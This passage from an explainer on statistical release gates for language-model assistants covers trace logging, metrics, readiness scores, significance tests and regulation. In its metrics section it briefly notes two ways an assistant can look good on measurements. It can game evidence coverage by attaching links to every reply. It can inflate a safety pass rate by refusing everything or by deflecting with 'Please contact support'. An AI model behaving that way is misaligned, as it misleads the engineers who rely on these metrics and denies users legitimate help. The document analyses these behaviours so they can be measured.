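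The log should also record every check's verdict, since one fault can hide another. The most common failure in Verma's study was valid-looking JSON inside a Markdown code fence, the marks that set off code in a chat window. The parser stopped at the fence and reported only a parsing error. After Verma removed the fences from 681 such replies, only 48% were valid, and most of the rest contained text that was too long.

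A team that counts only the first error in each reply can mistake newly exposed errors for a regression. In a small test with Claude Haiku 4.5, adding examples to the prompt cut fenced replies from 49% to 25% of attempts, while reported length errors rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. Including the length errors hidden inside fences, the rate was 37.8% before and 36.9% after, so the new prompt had mostly exposed existing errors.

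### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and the spans for one request together form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for the fields that describe a call to a model:

| Requirement level | Main fields |
|---|---|
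| Required | Type of operation, provider |
| Required when they apply or are available | Error type, requested model, random seed, conversation identifier |
| Recommended | Model that replied, sampling settings, stop reasons, token counts |
| Only if the operator opts in | Instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |

A span can therefore meet the standard without containing the prompt or the reply. The standard also has no fields for the seed prompt or the mutation history, so a fuzzing team has to add them.

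Verdicts go in a separate record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines one that contains the metric's name, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", an explanation, and the reply's identifier. The record also has an error field, so a team can distinguish a reply that failed from a judge that crashed or timed out.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a new repository just for generative AI. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the move took place in June 2026 and that, on August 21, the new repository still had "Development" status and no official release.

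Software that claims to support the conventions may not follow them. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, reviewed many of the available libraries. Some used their own field names, some converted standard names into private ones, and one sent every number as text. Groves warns that a mismatched name can put zeros on a dashboard without causing an error. In a release gate, a token count of zero would make a build look free to run, so it would pass any cost limit. A gate should reject missing or impossible values. A team can also test its logging by sending a request whose token count it already knows.

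### Full logs and privacy

Prompts and replies are the most important fields for a replay, but also the most likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry therefore recommends that software leave them out by default. An operator can choose to record them in the spans (OpenTelemetry gives the example of a pre-production environment) or keep them in a separate store with its own access rules and put only a reference in the span.

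Logs from fuzzing before release can contain personal data, even though a program invents most of the prompts. Many teams take seed prompts from real conversations, and if the assistant is connected to a live order database, its tool results will put real names and addresses in the log.

Redacting logs protects customers but can make a failure impossible to reproduce. If the log replaces "ordr 4417" with "[ORDER]", a replay gives the model different tokens. A hash, a short code computed from the text, can show that two inputs were identical, but the team can't replay a request from it. The simplest solution is to connect the test endpoint to a database of invented customers and rewrite any real messages before using them as seeds, so that the team can keep complete logs.

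Failures that real customers report are harder to replay, because once the team deletes a customer's message, it can only count the failure. Before deleting the message, the team should try to write an invented one that causes the same failure. Wang advises that before operators record any content, they decide which environments may capture it, what to filter out, how long to keep it, and who may read it.

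### The usual metrics

The definitions of task success, evidence coverage and safety pass rate below follow *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), a study of a release gate for a marketing assistant.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Schema validity | Replies that fit the schema / all replies |
| Task success | Tests with no detected issue / all tests |
| Evidence coverage | Replies that cite a source / replies that needed one |
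| Safety pass rate | Safety tests passed / all safety tests |
| Refusal rate on harmless input | Harmless prompts refused / harmless prompts sent |
| 95th-percentile latency | The value at position 0.95n, rounded up, when n latencies run from fastest to slowest |
| Cost per success | Total spending / tasks completed |
| Regression rate | Previously correct answers now wrong / previously correct answers |
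| At least one of k | Prompts with one or more successes in k attempts / all prompts |
| All of k | Prompts with k successes in k attempts / all prompts |

The **schema validity** rate depends on how a team counts retries. In Verma's study, 75.7% of first attempts and 71.8% of all attempts were valid, while 97.4% of runs completed all three steps. A team could report any of these as its success rate. Failures can also come from a flaw in the schema. The study's schema required identifiers to start with a letter, so "888_7th_avenue" failed even though it matched the street address the model had converted.

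**Task success** covers only the issues the checks test for. Two early builds of the marketing assistant scored 100%, although they cited a source in only half of the replies that needed one. The score also depends on the test set. It tended to fall as the set grew from 59 to 133 tests, which Maiorano attributes to harder questions. Comparing scores on the same questions in every run would show whether the assistant had also become worse.

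**Evidence coverage** is easy to game because an assistant can attach a link to every reply. Maiorano's check detects whether a reply has a citation, so a person still has to determine whether the source supports the claim.

A release gate needs both the **safety pass rate** and the **refusal rate on harmless input**, because an assistant can score perfectly on the first (100%) by refusing everything and on the second (0%) by answering everything. The safety pass rate overstates protection if the tests contain only attacks the developers have already defended against. The refusal rate misses evasions such as "Please contact support" unless the oracle counts them as refusals.

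The **95th-percentile latency** doesn't show how long the slowest replies take. With 60 replies, it is the latency of the 57th fastest, so the last three can take any length of time without changing it. It also doesn't reflect requests that never finish if the team leaves them out of the calculation. In the vLLM slowdown that Zhao and colleagues found, most of the ordinary requests never received a first token. Repeating similar prompts can make replies faster in a test than in real use, because the engine reuses cached work.

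Cost per call can make an unreliable model look cheap. In Verma's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, when three would have been enough without failures. A gate that measures only quality can also miss large cost differences. In an example from Batzner and colleagues, two programs for running agents, Codex and OpenClaw, had the same accuracy on one benchmark with the same model, but Codex was cheaper.

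**The regression rate** can be high even when nothing has changed. Suppose a build has an 80% chance of answering each prompt correctly. If the team runs the same build again, about 20% of the previously correct answers will be wrong. To reduce this effect, a team can count an answer as previously correct only if the old build got it right in several runs.

**Success over k attempts** can look excellent or poor for the same model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

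P(at least one of k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(all of k) = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 5, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.999%, and the chance that all five succeed is 59%. The first measure is useful when a program can test the attempts and keep one that works, as with code. The shop's customer receives only one reply, so a high "at least one" score means little. The formulas give wrong results when prompts differ in difficulty. If the model always succeeds on half of the prompts and always fails on the rest, both measures are 50% for any k.

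### The LLM Readiness Harness

Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, describes a system that records traces, calculates metrics, combines them into a score, and blocks releases that fail. It tests two kinds of work: sending support tickets to the right department and answering questions from retrieved documents. Its spans follow a request through the application:

| Span | Operation | Main fields |
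|---|---|---|
| infer | The whole request | Pipeline version, latency, token counts, estimated cost |
| route.classify | Choosing a department | Chosen label, confidence |
| respond.finalize | Deciding whether to involve a person | Decision, latency |
| rag.retrieve | Finding documents | Number requested, documents found |
| rag.generate | Writing the answer | Model, provider, whether the cache was used |
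| validate.policy | Checking the rules | Pass or fail, types of violation |

The fields in these spans can show whether a bad answer came from the wrong documents or from how the model wrote the answer. They do not include the prompt, the reply or the temperature, so engineers could not replay a request from the spans alone. The harness hashes ticket identifiers and can leave out customers' text.

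The readiness score is a weighted average of the metrics that are present:

R = Σ_{i∈P} w_i m_i / Σ_{i∈P} w_i

P is the set of metrics present, m_i is the value of metric i on a scale from 0 to 1, and w_i is its weight. The weights depend on which of three scenarios the team chooses. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a promise about how well a service will perform, and the harness uses it for latency.

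| Metric | Cost first | Risk first | SLA first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow success | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Policy compliance | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness to the documents | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Retrieval | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SLA (latency) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Leaving out a metric makes sense when it does not apply, such as retrieval in a ticket test, but is risky when the metric is missing because its check failed to run. Suppose a ticket build under the risk-first weights scores 0.9 for workflow, 1 for policy, 0.5 for faithfulness, 0.8 for cost and 1 for latency, which gives a readiness of 0.84. If the faithfulness check crashes, readiness rises to 0.95. The harness reports missing metrics beside the score, but this helps only if someone reads the report or the gate requires certain metrics to be present.

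### Comparing models with one score

Maiorano tested three OpenAI models on finance questions from the FiQA dataset. Each run used 60 questions, and the table shows averages over three runs with SLA-first weights and five retrieved passages per question. Faithfulness is an automated estimate of how well the passages support the answer.

| Model | Readiness | Faithfulness | 95th-percentile latency |
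|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.808 | 0.777 | 4.0 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.782 | 0.665 | 3.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.710 | 0.387 | 9.0 s |

On a set of scientific claims, the models were much closer, with scores of 0.811, 0.798 and 0.798.

Most of the readiness gap between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.2 on the finance questions comes from faithfulness rather than GPT-5.2's slowness. Workflow success and policy do not apply to these questions, so the remaining weights add up to 0.65, and faithfulness counts for 0.15 / 0.65, or 23%, of the score. The faithfulness gap of 0.39 between the two models therefore accounts for 0.090 of their 0.098 gap in readiness. Latency counts for 46% of the score but can have contributed very little to the gap, most likely because all three models met a generous latency limit.

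The ranking therefore depends largely on the faithfulness estimate, which Maiorano did not check against human ratings. Maiorano suggests that GPT-5.2 may have paraphrased more and lost points for this on the automated measure. The prompt was also not adapted to the newer model.

Estimated cost differed little between the models. In one group of runs on the scientific claims, it was $0.0076 for GPT-4.1 mini, $0.0077 for GPT-4.1 and $0.0080 for GPT-5.2. These estimates are surprisingly close for models of different sizes, so the harness may have applied one price to all of them.

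A different way of scoring latency would let the weights reverse the order. With three retrieved passages instead of five, GPT-4.1 had a faithfulness of 0.61 and a latency of 3.35 seconds, while GPT-4.1 mini had 0.71 and 4.24 seconds. Their retrieval scores were equal. Suppose the latency score fell steadily from 1 at zero seconds to 0 at ten seconds. The weighted averages of faithfulness and latency would then be:

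| Weights | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Risk first | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SLA first | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Each model ranks first once, although neither has changed. Maiorano also ranked the harness's actual runs under other weights. One alternative set of weights, which appears to leave out cost, changed the top run in all six comparisons on document questions. In three of them, only one of the original top five runs stayed in the top five, possibly because retrieving more passages improves the retrieval score but costs more.

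### The planted regressions

A weighted average can also hide a serious failure. With the SLA-first weights on tickets, policy counts for 0.15 / 0.90, so a build that broke the rules on every ticket would score only 0.17 lower on readiness than one that never broke them. The harness therefore makes policy a separate condition that a high score cannot override.

Maiorano tested the gate with two deliberately damaged versions of the prompt. One removed key safety rules, and the other, which was milder, biased the choice of department. Each version ran on 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets, and the gate compared the results with those of the original prompt.

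| Tickets | Change | Policy compliance | Workflow success | Correct department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Rules removed | 0.967 → 0 | 0.267 → 0 | 0.283 → 0.350 |
| IT | Rules removed | 0.933 → 0 | 0.333 → 0 | 0.383 → 0.400 |
| Customer support | Biased routing | 0.967 → 0.883 | 0.267 → 0.300 | 0.283 → 0.350 |
| IT | Biased routing | 0.933 → 0.915 | 0.333 → 0.305 | 0.383 → 0.373 |

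The gate rejected all four. Removing the rules cut policy compliance by 0.97 and 0.93, while more tickets went to the correct department. A gate that measured only routing accuracy would have scored the dangerous prompt higher. Still, the regression was easy to detect because every ticket failed the policy check.

The milder version is a harder test because policy compliance on IT tickets fell by only 0.02. The published rates are consistent with 56 compliant replies out of 60 before the change and 54 out of 59 after it, a rise from four violations to five. Workflow success fell by about two tickets. The gate's verdict depended on a difference of one or two tickets, which could easily be chance.

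In the same study, compliance varied between runs of the same prompt. Maiorano ran each of two ordinary prompts on 200 IT tickets with three random seeds, and compliance ranged from 0.940 to 0.965 with one prompt and from 0.850 to 0.905 with the other. Both ranges are wider than the drop in compliance that accompanied the rejection.

All four candidates were damaged, so a gate that rejected every build would have done equally well. The experiment also needed an undamaged candidate. Running the original prompt many times against its own baseline would show how often the gate blocks an unchanged build.

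The "hard" condition must also have allowed some violations. The original prompt broke the rules on two customer-support tickets and four IT tickets, so a gate that required perfect compliance would have rejected this baseline.

Maiorano describes the second of the two ordinary prompts as faster on both sets of tickets and better at routing IT tickets. But its average policy compliance was about 8 percentage points lower on both sets, roughly the same drop as in the biased customer-support version that the gate rejected. The team would probably have blocked its own prompt update if it had applied the same standard.

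Comparing a build with its predecessor also does not show that either is good enough to release. GPT-4.1 sent about 40% of the IT tickets to the correct department, while a simple classifier trained on labelled tickets sent 88% to the correct one.

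## Thresholds and the decision to release, hold or roll back

A team needs a rule to turn metrics into a release decision, and the rule can take three forms. A fixed threshold compares the metric with a number chosen in advance, such as 95% of replies correct. A comparison with the previous version blocks a build that is worse by more than a set tolerance. A zero-failure condition blocks a build if any test fails.

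A fixed threshold of 95% allows the release of a build that has fallen from 99% to 96%. Comparing each build with the previous release can catch that drop, but it can miss small losses that add up. Ten releases that each lose two points, all within tolerance, lower a service from 95% to 75%. A zero-failure condition gets stricter with every added test. A build that answers correctly 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests and a 37% chance of passing 1,000. The condition therefore suits tests that a sound build always passes, such as replaying a saved crash trace.

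Some gates combine these rules. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes one for a small model that trains on problems it generates. A new version must beat the current one in a statistical test, and its accuracy must not drop by more than five points on the test set of any earlier release or by more than two points on a fixed set of general tasks. If a release goes badly, a rollback command returns the service to the version the current one was trained from.

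### False blocks and false passes

Suppose the shop requires at least 95 good replies to 100 prompts drawn at random. If the build's true pass rate is p, the chance that it gets through is

P(pass) = Σ_{k=95}^{100} C(100, k) p^k (1 − p)^(100−k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 100. A build with a true rate of 97% meets the standard, but the gate blocks it 8.1% of the time. A build at 93% does not meet the standard, but it passes 29.1% of the time. More prompts reduce both errors:

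| True pass rate | Error | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | False block | 8.1% | 1.0% | Under 0.1% |
| 93% | False pass | 29.1% | 6.6% | Under 1% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the shop requires 96 good replies out of 100, the chance of wrongly passing a build that gives 93% good replies falls to 16%, but the chance of wrongly blocking one that gives 97% rises to 18%. A build very close to the threshold still has a nearly even chance of passing or failing with any practical number of prompts.

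These figures assume independent prompts, but fuzzed prompts often aren't independent. If 100 prompts are ten variants each of ten seeds, and results for variants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 27 independent prompts. *The Frontier Must Grow* handles this by counting each family of items once in its statistical test.

Extra prompts help only if some of them test what has changed. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied release gates for code that models had repaired after a change in a software library or runtime. With typical inputs, the gate released 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that tested the documented change cut that to 6.5%.

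### Inconclusive results

A gate that can only pass or block a build will often do so on too little evidence. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an AI agent may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next even though nothing has changed. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression testing agents, therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate, then passes the build if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails it if the whole interval is below. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and more evidence is needed.

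Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of trials. After 50 trials the confidence interval starts at 79%, and after 100 it starts at 83%, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 trials it starts just above 85%, so the agent passes.

This rule is hard to satisfy when the threshold is high. With the shop's 100 prompts and 95% threshold, only a perfect score would pass, and a build with a true rate of 97% gets a perfect score about 5% of the time. Scores from 91 to 99 would be inconclusive. The shop would avoid most of its false passes, but somebody would have to handle nearly every build by hand or pay for more tests.

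### Paired comparison

A team that runs the old and new builds on the same prompts can get more out of each prompt. Suppose the old build answers 190 of 200 prompts correctly and the new one 182. The new build got ten prompts wrong that the old one got right, and two right that the old one got wrong. If the builds were equally good, each of these 12 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of ten or more losses would then be

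P = [C(12,10) + C(12,11) + C(12,12)] / 2^12 = (66 + 12 + 1) / 4096 = 1.9%

This is a one-sided version of McNemar's exact test. If the team compared 190 out of 200 with 182 out of 200 as though the scores came from different prompts, the corresponding p-value would be about 6%. At the usual 5% level, only the paired test detects the regression. It also allows for random sampling, which produces both gains and losses, whereas a regression rate counts only the losses.

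*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares tests for small evaluations and recommends a variant called McNemar's mid-p for pass-or-fail data. This variant counts only half the probability of the observed result, which gives 1.1% here. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, uses the exact test when fewer than 25 prompts changed.

### Failing to find harm

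Many teams block a build only if it tests significantly worse than its predecessor. This rule is backwards, because a smaller or noisier test makes a bad build easier to release. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) distinguishes it from two other rules. Let D̂ be the measured change in score, ε the tolerated drop, σ the standard error of D̂, and z = 1.645. In the paper's example, ε is 5 percentage points, σ is 10 points, and the new build's true score is 20 points lower. The table adds to this example the point estimate's result and the results for an unchanged build, calculated under the same assumptions.

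| Rule | Releases the build if | Chance of releasing the worse build | Chance of releasing an unchanged build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε | 6.7% | 69% |
| No detected harm | D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε | 56% | 98% |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε | 0.08% | 13% |

Under a non-inferiority rule, the team releases a build only if the data show that any drop in quality is smaller than the tolerance. This protects strongly against larger drops, but it blocks most sound builds when the test is small. If the team collects enough data to reduce the standard error to 2 points, an unchanged build passes 80% of the time.

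Zhang and colleagues also met this problem when they updated a small network that reads handwritten digits. They tested it on 35 to 37 examples of each digit and allowed a drop of three points. Continued training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but every candidate they put through the gate failed, so the procedure kept the old network each time.

AgentAssay's rule for regressions falls between the two approaches. It passes a build if the test finds no significant drop and had enough trials that it would probably have found one. It fails a build only if the measured drop is statistically significant and at least as large as the tolerance. If the true drop exactly equals the tolerance, the measured drop would fall short of it about half the time, so the detection rate would be closer to 50%. Most of the remaining cases would be inconclusive. This conflicts with Bhardwaj's proof,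 which is meant to show that the rule detects a true drop of that size with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

### Several metrics at once

If a gate has five independent metrics and each wrongly blocks a sound build 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

Nearly one in four sound builds would be blocked. Related metrics tend to fail together, which lowers the figure. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence of a failure on each metric. With a 1% false-alarm rate per metric, the share of sound builds blocked falls to 4.9%. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with α/m for m tests, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on.

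This remedy increases false passes, because blocking on any metric now requires stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues simulated a build that was slightly beyond its tolerance on one of 32 groups of prompts and better than its predecessor on the rest. With corrected tests for harm, the gate released it in 99.7% of trials. With an uncorrected non-inferiority test on every group, the gate released it in 2.6%, because a bad build must pass the test for the group where it is worse, however many other tests it passes.

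Requiring a build to pass several non-inferiority tests also blocks some sound builds. If an unchanged build has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. A team can block fewer sound builds by requiring non-inferiority only for the metrics where a drop would do serious damage.

### Stopping early and trying again

When each test is expensive, a team can check the evidence as it arrives. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for industrial quality control. Suppose a good agent succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 80%. After each trial, the program adds

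ln(probability of this result at 80% / probability of this result at 90%)

to a running score. A success adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, and a failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693. The agent passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. These limits allow about 5% false blocks and 10% false passes. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail.

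The test needs about 54 trials on average for either agent, compared with 102 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. An agent halfway between the two needs around 80 trials. Bhardwaj's worked example gives averages of 52 and 34 trials against a fixed 109, but the paper's formulas do not produce the 34 or the 109.

The saving matters more for agents that cost more to run. Bhardwaj estimates that 5,000 runs of a complex agent could cost $25,000 to $75,000, but the 7,605 runs in the paper's own experiments cost $227 in total.

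Stopping a test early is reliable only under a valid sequential rule, according to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations. Watching an ordinary test and stopping when the result looks good does not meet that requirement. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a sequential rule based on e-processes. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, such as that the build is below standard. It starts at 1 and, if the hypothesis is true, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check the measure after every reply and release the build if it reaches 20.

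Repeated attempts, like repeated looks, make a build more likely to pass. The shop's 93% build has a 29% chance of passing a single test of 100 fresh prompts, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of three such tests. Searching among different candidates is just as risky. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed an uncorrected test, a harmful one got through in 97.5% of trials. They recommend treating each repaired build as a new attempt, with new test data or a sequential plan fixed in advance.

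Guided fuzzers add another complication because they choose each prompt based on earlier replies. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a Bayesian stopping method and warns that adaptive selection of test items, or a change in the model during testing, may undermine the decision. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers statistical tests that stay valid when the tester chooses both the cases and the stopping point during testing. These tests can show that a weakness is not just due to chance.

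### A deployed gate under simulation

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses for assistants that answer from a client's documents. The gate's four outcomes are promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. Missing evidence can never lead to promotion, which prevents a crashed check from improving a build's result, as could happen in the Readiness Harness.

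From the test results, the gate estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three points below the old one's. It blocks the release if this probability is at least 80%. In the stricter of two profiles, it sends the build to a person if the probability is at least 40%. Because client data is confidential, Zeloni and colleagues measured the error rates on simulated results. The old version passed 86.5% of cases on average, and the new one was five points worse, unchanged, or five points better. The table shows the stricter profile alongside a simple gate that promotes any build whose measured pass rate drops by no more than three points.

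| New version | Cases | Simple gate promotes | AGO promotes | AGO sends to review | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| Worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Unchanged | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| Unchanged | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| Better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Even with 200 cases, more than one in five regressions gets through, and nearly one in four unchanged versions needs a review or is stopped. The gain over the simple gate comes from the lower cut-off for review. With the default cut-off of 50%, AGO promoted 30–44% of the worse versions, about as many as the simple gate, because the estimated probability reaches 50% when the measured drop is about three points.

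AGO also treats the two versions' results as independent, although both answer the same questions. This overstates the uncertainty and pulls the estimated probability towards 50%, so some blocks will become reviews. Zeloni and colleagues, however, call the assumption conservative and expect it to produce more blocks as well as more reviews. They list a paired version as future work.

They also don't let a judge model block releases until a team has validated it for the client's subject. They require at least 100 human-labelled cases for a serious check, and a new check whenever the judge changes. On a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 nano returned well-formed scores with plausible explanations every time. But in random pairs of one supported and one unsupported answer, it gave the supported answer the better score only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

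### Maiorano's self-testing gate

Maiorano's study of the marketing assistant is the fullest published account of a gate in use. The assistant combines eight specialised agents, runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was still in internal testing. Each merge into the main code triggered a set of test questions. The gate promoted a build that met all five thresholds, rolled back one that fell below 70% of any target, and held anything in between for the engineers to examine.

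| Metric | Threshold | Rollback below | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context preservation | 90% | 63% | 100% every time |
| 95th-percentile latency | Under 15 s | Not stated | 8.0–14.6 s |
| Safety pass rate | 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage | 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

Context preservation is the share of multi-turn research tests in which the assistant kept track of the earlier conversation. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate promoted 36 runs, rolled back two and held none. Maiorano concludes that the gate effectively enforced release discipline.

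The evidence for this is thin. The only two rollbacks were in the first two runs, when evidence coverage was 50%. Coverage rose to 100% in the third run and never fell below 86% after that. No other metric ever missed its threshold, so a gate that checked only evidence coverage would have made the same 38 decisions. Coverage may also have been measured on only a few questions. The later values of 86% and 90% are consistent with six out of seven and nine out of ten, but the paper doesn't report the counts.

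Two of the other metrics never changed as a result of changes to the assistant. Context preservation was always 100%, and the safety pass rate changed only when the test set did. For example, the pass rate was 97% in all nine runs with 59 tests and 96% in all eight runs with 106 tests. The same tests may have failed every time, or the metric may have been insensitive to the changes between releases.

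Maiorano also recalculated the decisions with one metric removed at a time. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted two builds with "severe failures". The full gate promoted none, but it could not have done so, because a severe failure meant a build that the full gate had rolled back. An independent test would need a separate record of which builds were bad, such as user complaints. Maiorano reports that no promoted build led to a rollback in a later run, but the later runs used the same gate.

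The decision code printed in the paper treats every metric as better when higher, including latency, so it would hold a build for answering in under 15 seconds and roll it back for answering in under 10.5. Applied to the 38 runs, it gives ten rollbacks, 28 holds and no promotions, which does not match the published results. The team presumably ran different code, but anyone who copies the printed version will have a gate that rejects fast builds. Testing the gate on a few invented sets of metrics with known correct decisions would catch this error.

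The gate's median run took just under seven minutes and its longest about 13. Each extra test added about six seconds, so 1,000 tests run one after another would take roughly 100 minutes. The larger samples that reduce false passes would therefore be practical for a nightly run, or for every merge if the tests ran in parallel.

### The comparison with human reviewers

To compare the gate with human judgment, Maiorano took 60 replies, 20 that had failed the automated checks and 40 that had passed. Two people and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed them without seeing the automated verdicts. The gate's Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means no better than chance, was 0.17 with the first person, 0.00 with the second and 0.13 with the judge. The two people's kappa with each other was 0.36. The published figures imply these counts:

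| Reviewer | Rejected, of 20 replies the checks failed | Rejected, of 40 replies the checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 6 |
| Second person | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 9 |

The second person rejected 10% of each group, so the automated verdict gave no information about that person's opinion.

Maiorano explains that the gate and the reviewers checked different things. Of the 20 failed replies, 16 had taken longer than 15 seconds and four had problems with routing or the extraction of metrics. Readers cannot see such faults in the text, which is a good explanation for why reviewers accepted most of the failed replies. The 16 slow replies also suggest that "task success" partly measures speed, which may explain some of the −0.47 correlation Maiorano found between task success and latency.

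The explanation does not excuse the replies that passed the checks but that reviewers rejected. The nine that the judge rejected included truncated answers, invented product features, generic replies to specific questions, and answers in the wrong language, all failures of output integrity that the gate was supposed to prevent. The two people rejected 15% and 10% of the passed replies, while the gate reported an average task success of 98%. The rejection rates are rough because they come from only 40 replies, selected to cover different categories of question. Even so, the assistant would probably have cleared the 80% threshold by either person's standard, so the low agreement is more reason to doubt the metric than the decisions to promote.

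Maiorano also wrote the study of the Readiness Harness, so the two do not amount to independent support for this kind of gate.

### Choosing a threshold

Maiorano set most thresholds by measuring how the assistant normally performed and subtracting a margin. Task success had been 92–95% before the study, so a threshold of 80% left room for harder questions. Maiorano based the latency limit on users' tendency to give up after 15 seconds. A wide margin prevents false blocks, but it also lets large regressions through. If task success fell from 98% to 85%, about 16 of 106 tests would fail instead of two, and the build would still pass more than nine times in ten. A paired comparison with the previous build would easily detect a drop of that size.

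Another approach starts from the cost of each error. If a false block costs B and a false pass costs A, blocking is cheaper on average when the probability that the build is bad exceeds

B / (A + B)

Suppose a needless delay costs the shop $2,000, and a bad release costs $18,000 in wrong refunds and lost customers. The shop should then block any build with more than a 10% chance of being bad. In practice, these costs are hard to estimate and fall on different people. A false block causes delays and extra work for the team, while customers bear much of the harm from a false pass. Customers also lose when a false block delays a repair they need. A team that considers only its own losses will be too willing to release builds, so someone responsible for customers should help set the threshold.

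The harm a failure does also depends on the metric. An extra second of latency may mildly annoy users, whereas one leaked address can do lasting harm. AGO therefore has a fixed list of critical failures, including leaked personal data and missing source documents, any one of which blocks the release whatever the other scores are. For most other metrics, each client's settings determine whether a failure blocks the release, leads to a review or only appears in the report.

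### Legal and official requirements

European Union law will require some developers to set thresholds in advance. Article 9 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be tested before they go on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose (the European Commission's *Article 9* gives the amended text). High-risk systems include those for listed uses such as recruitment, and safety components of certain regulated products. A shop's refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

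Article 9 sets no threshold values and does not define a probabilistic threshold. It seems natural to read the term as a rule that states both a required pass rate and the accepted chance of error. The article also requires someone to judge the remaining risk acceptable, so passing the gate would not be enough by itself.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies to the system in operation, so logs from fuzzing before release would not satisfy it, although the same logging software could be used for both.

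Neither duty applies yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that an amendment adopted in 2026 delayed the whole part of the Act that contains both articles. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. Developers therefore have little official help in deciding what threshold is appropriate.

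Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and deals mainly with measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on draft practices meant to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. Another NIST report, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends statistical models that estimate each test item's difficulty and how much each source of variation contributes to the result. For a release gate, such a model could help distinguish a worse build from a harder set of questions, which Maiorano could not do. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method, published by NIST in August 2026, for organisations to design their own assessments.

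Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes. The document does not cover building evaluations, interpreting their results, red teaming or testing agents. A team could use it to run a test more carefully, but would still have to decide which result should stop a release.

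## Should a model failure block a release as a failed unit test does?

A conventional build doesn't ship while a unit test is failing. Some teams want to apply the same rule to language models, so that a bad reply to a fuzzed prompt blocks the release until someone fixes the cause.

### The case for blocking

People easily overlook a failure on a dashboard, but a blocked release makes someone read the model's reply. *AEVAL* (2026), which presents an automated test system for agent skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks), describes the usual alternative, in which a developer runs a demo, watches the agent, and forms an impression.

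A blocking rule also sets the standard before anyone is in a hurry. The evening before a launch, a team can persuade itself that a 94.6% pass rate is close enough to 95%, or that one wrong refund was a fluke. A rule that any failure blocks the release leaves less to argue about. If an old fault comes back, a saved test will catch it even if the engineer who first found it has left.

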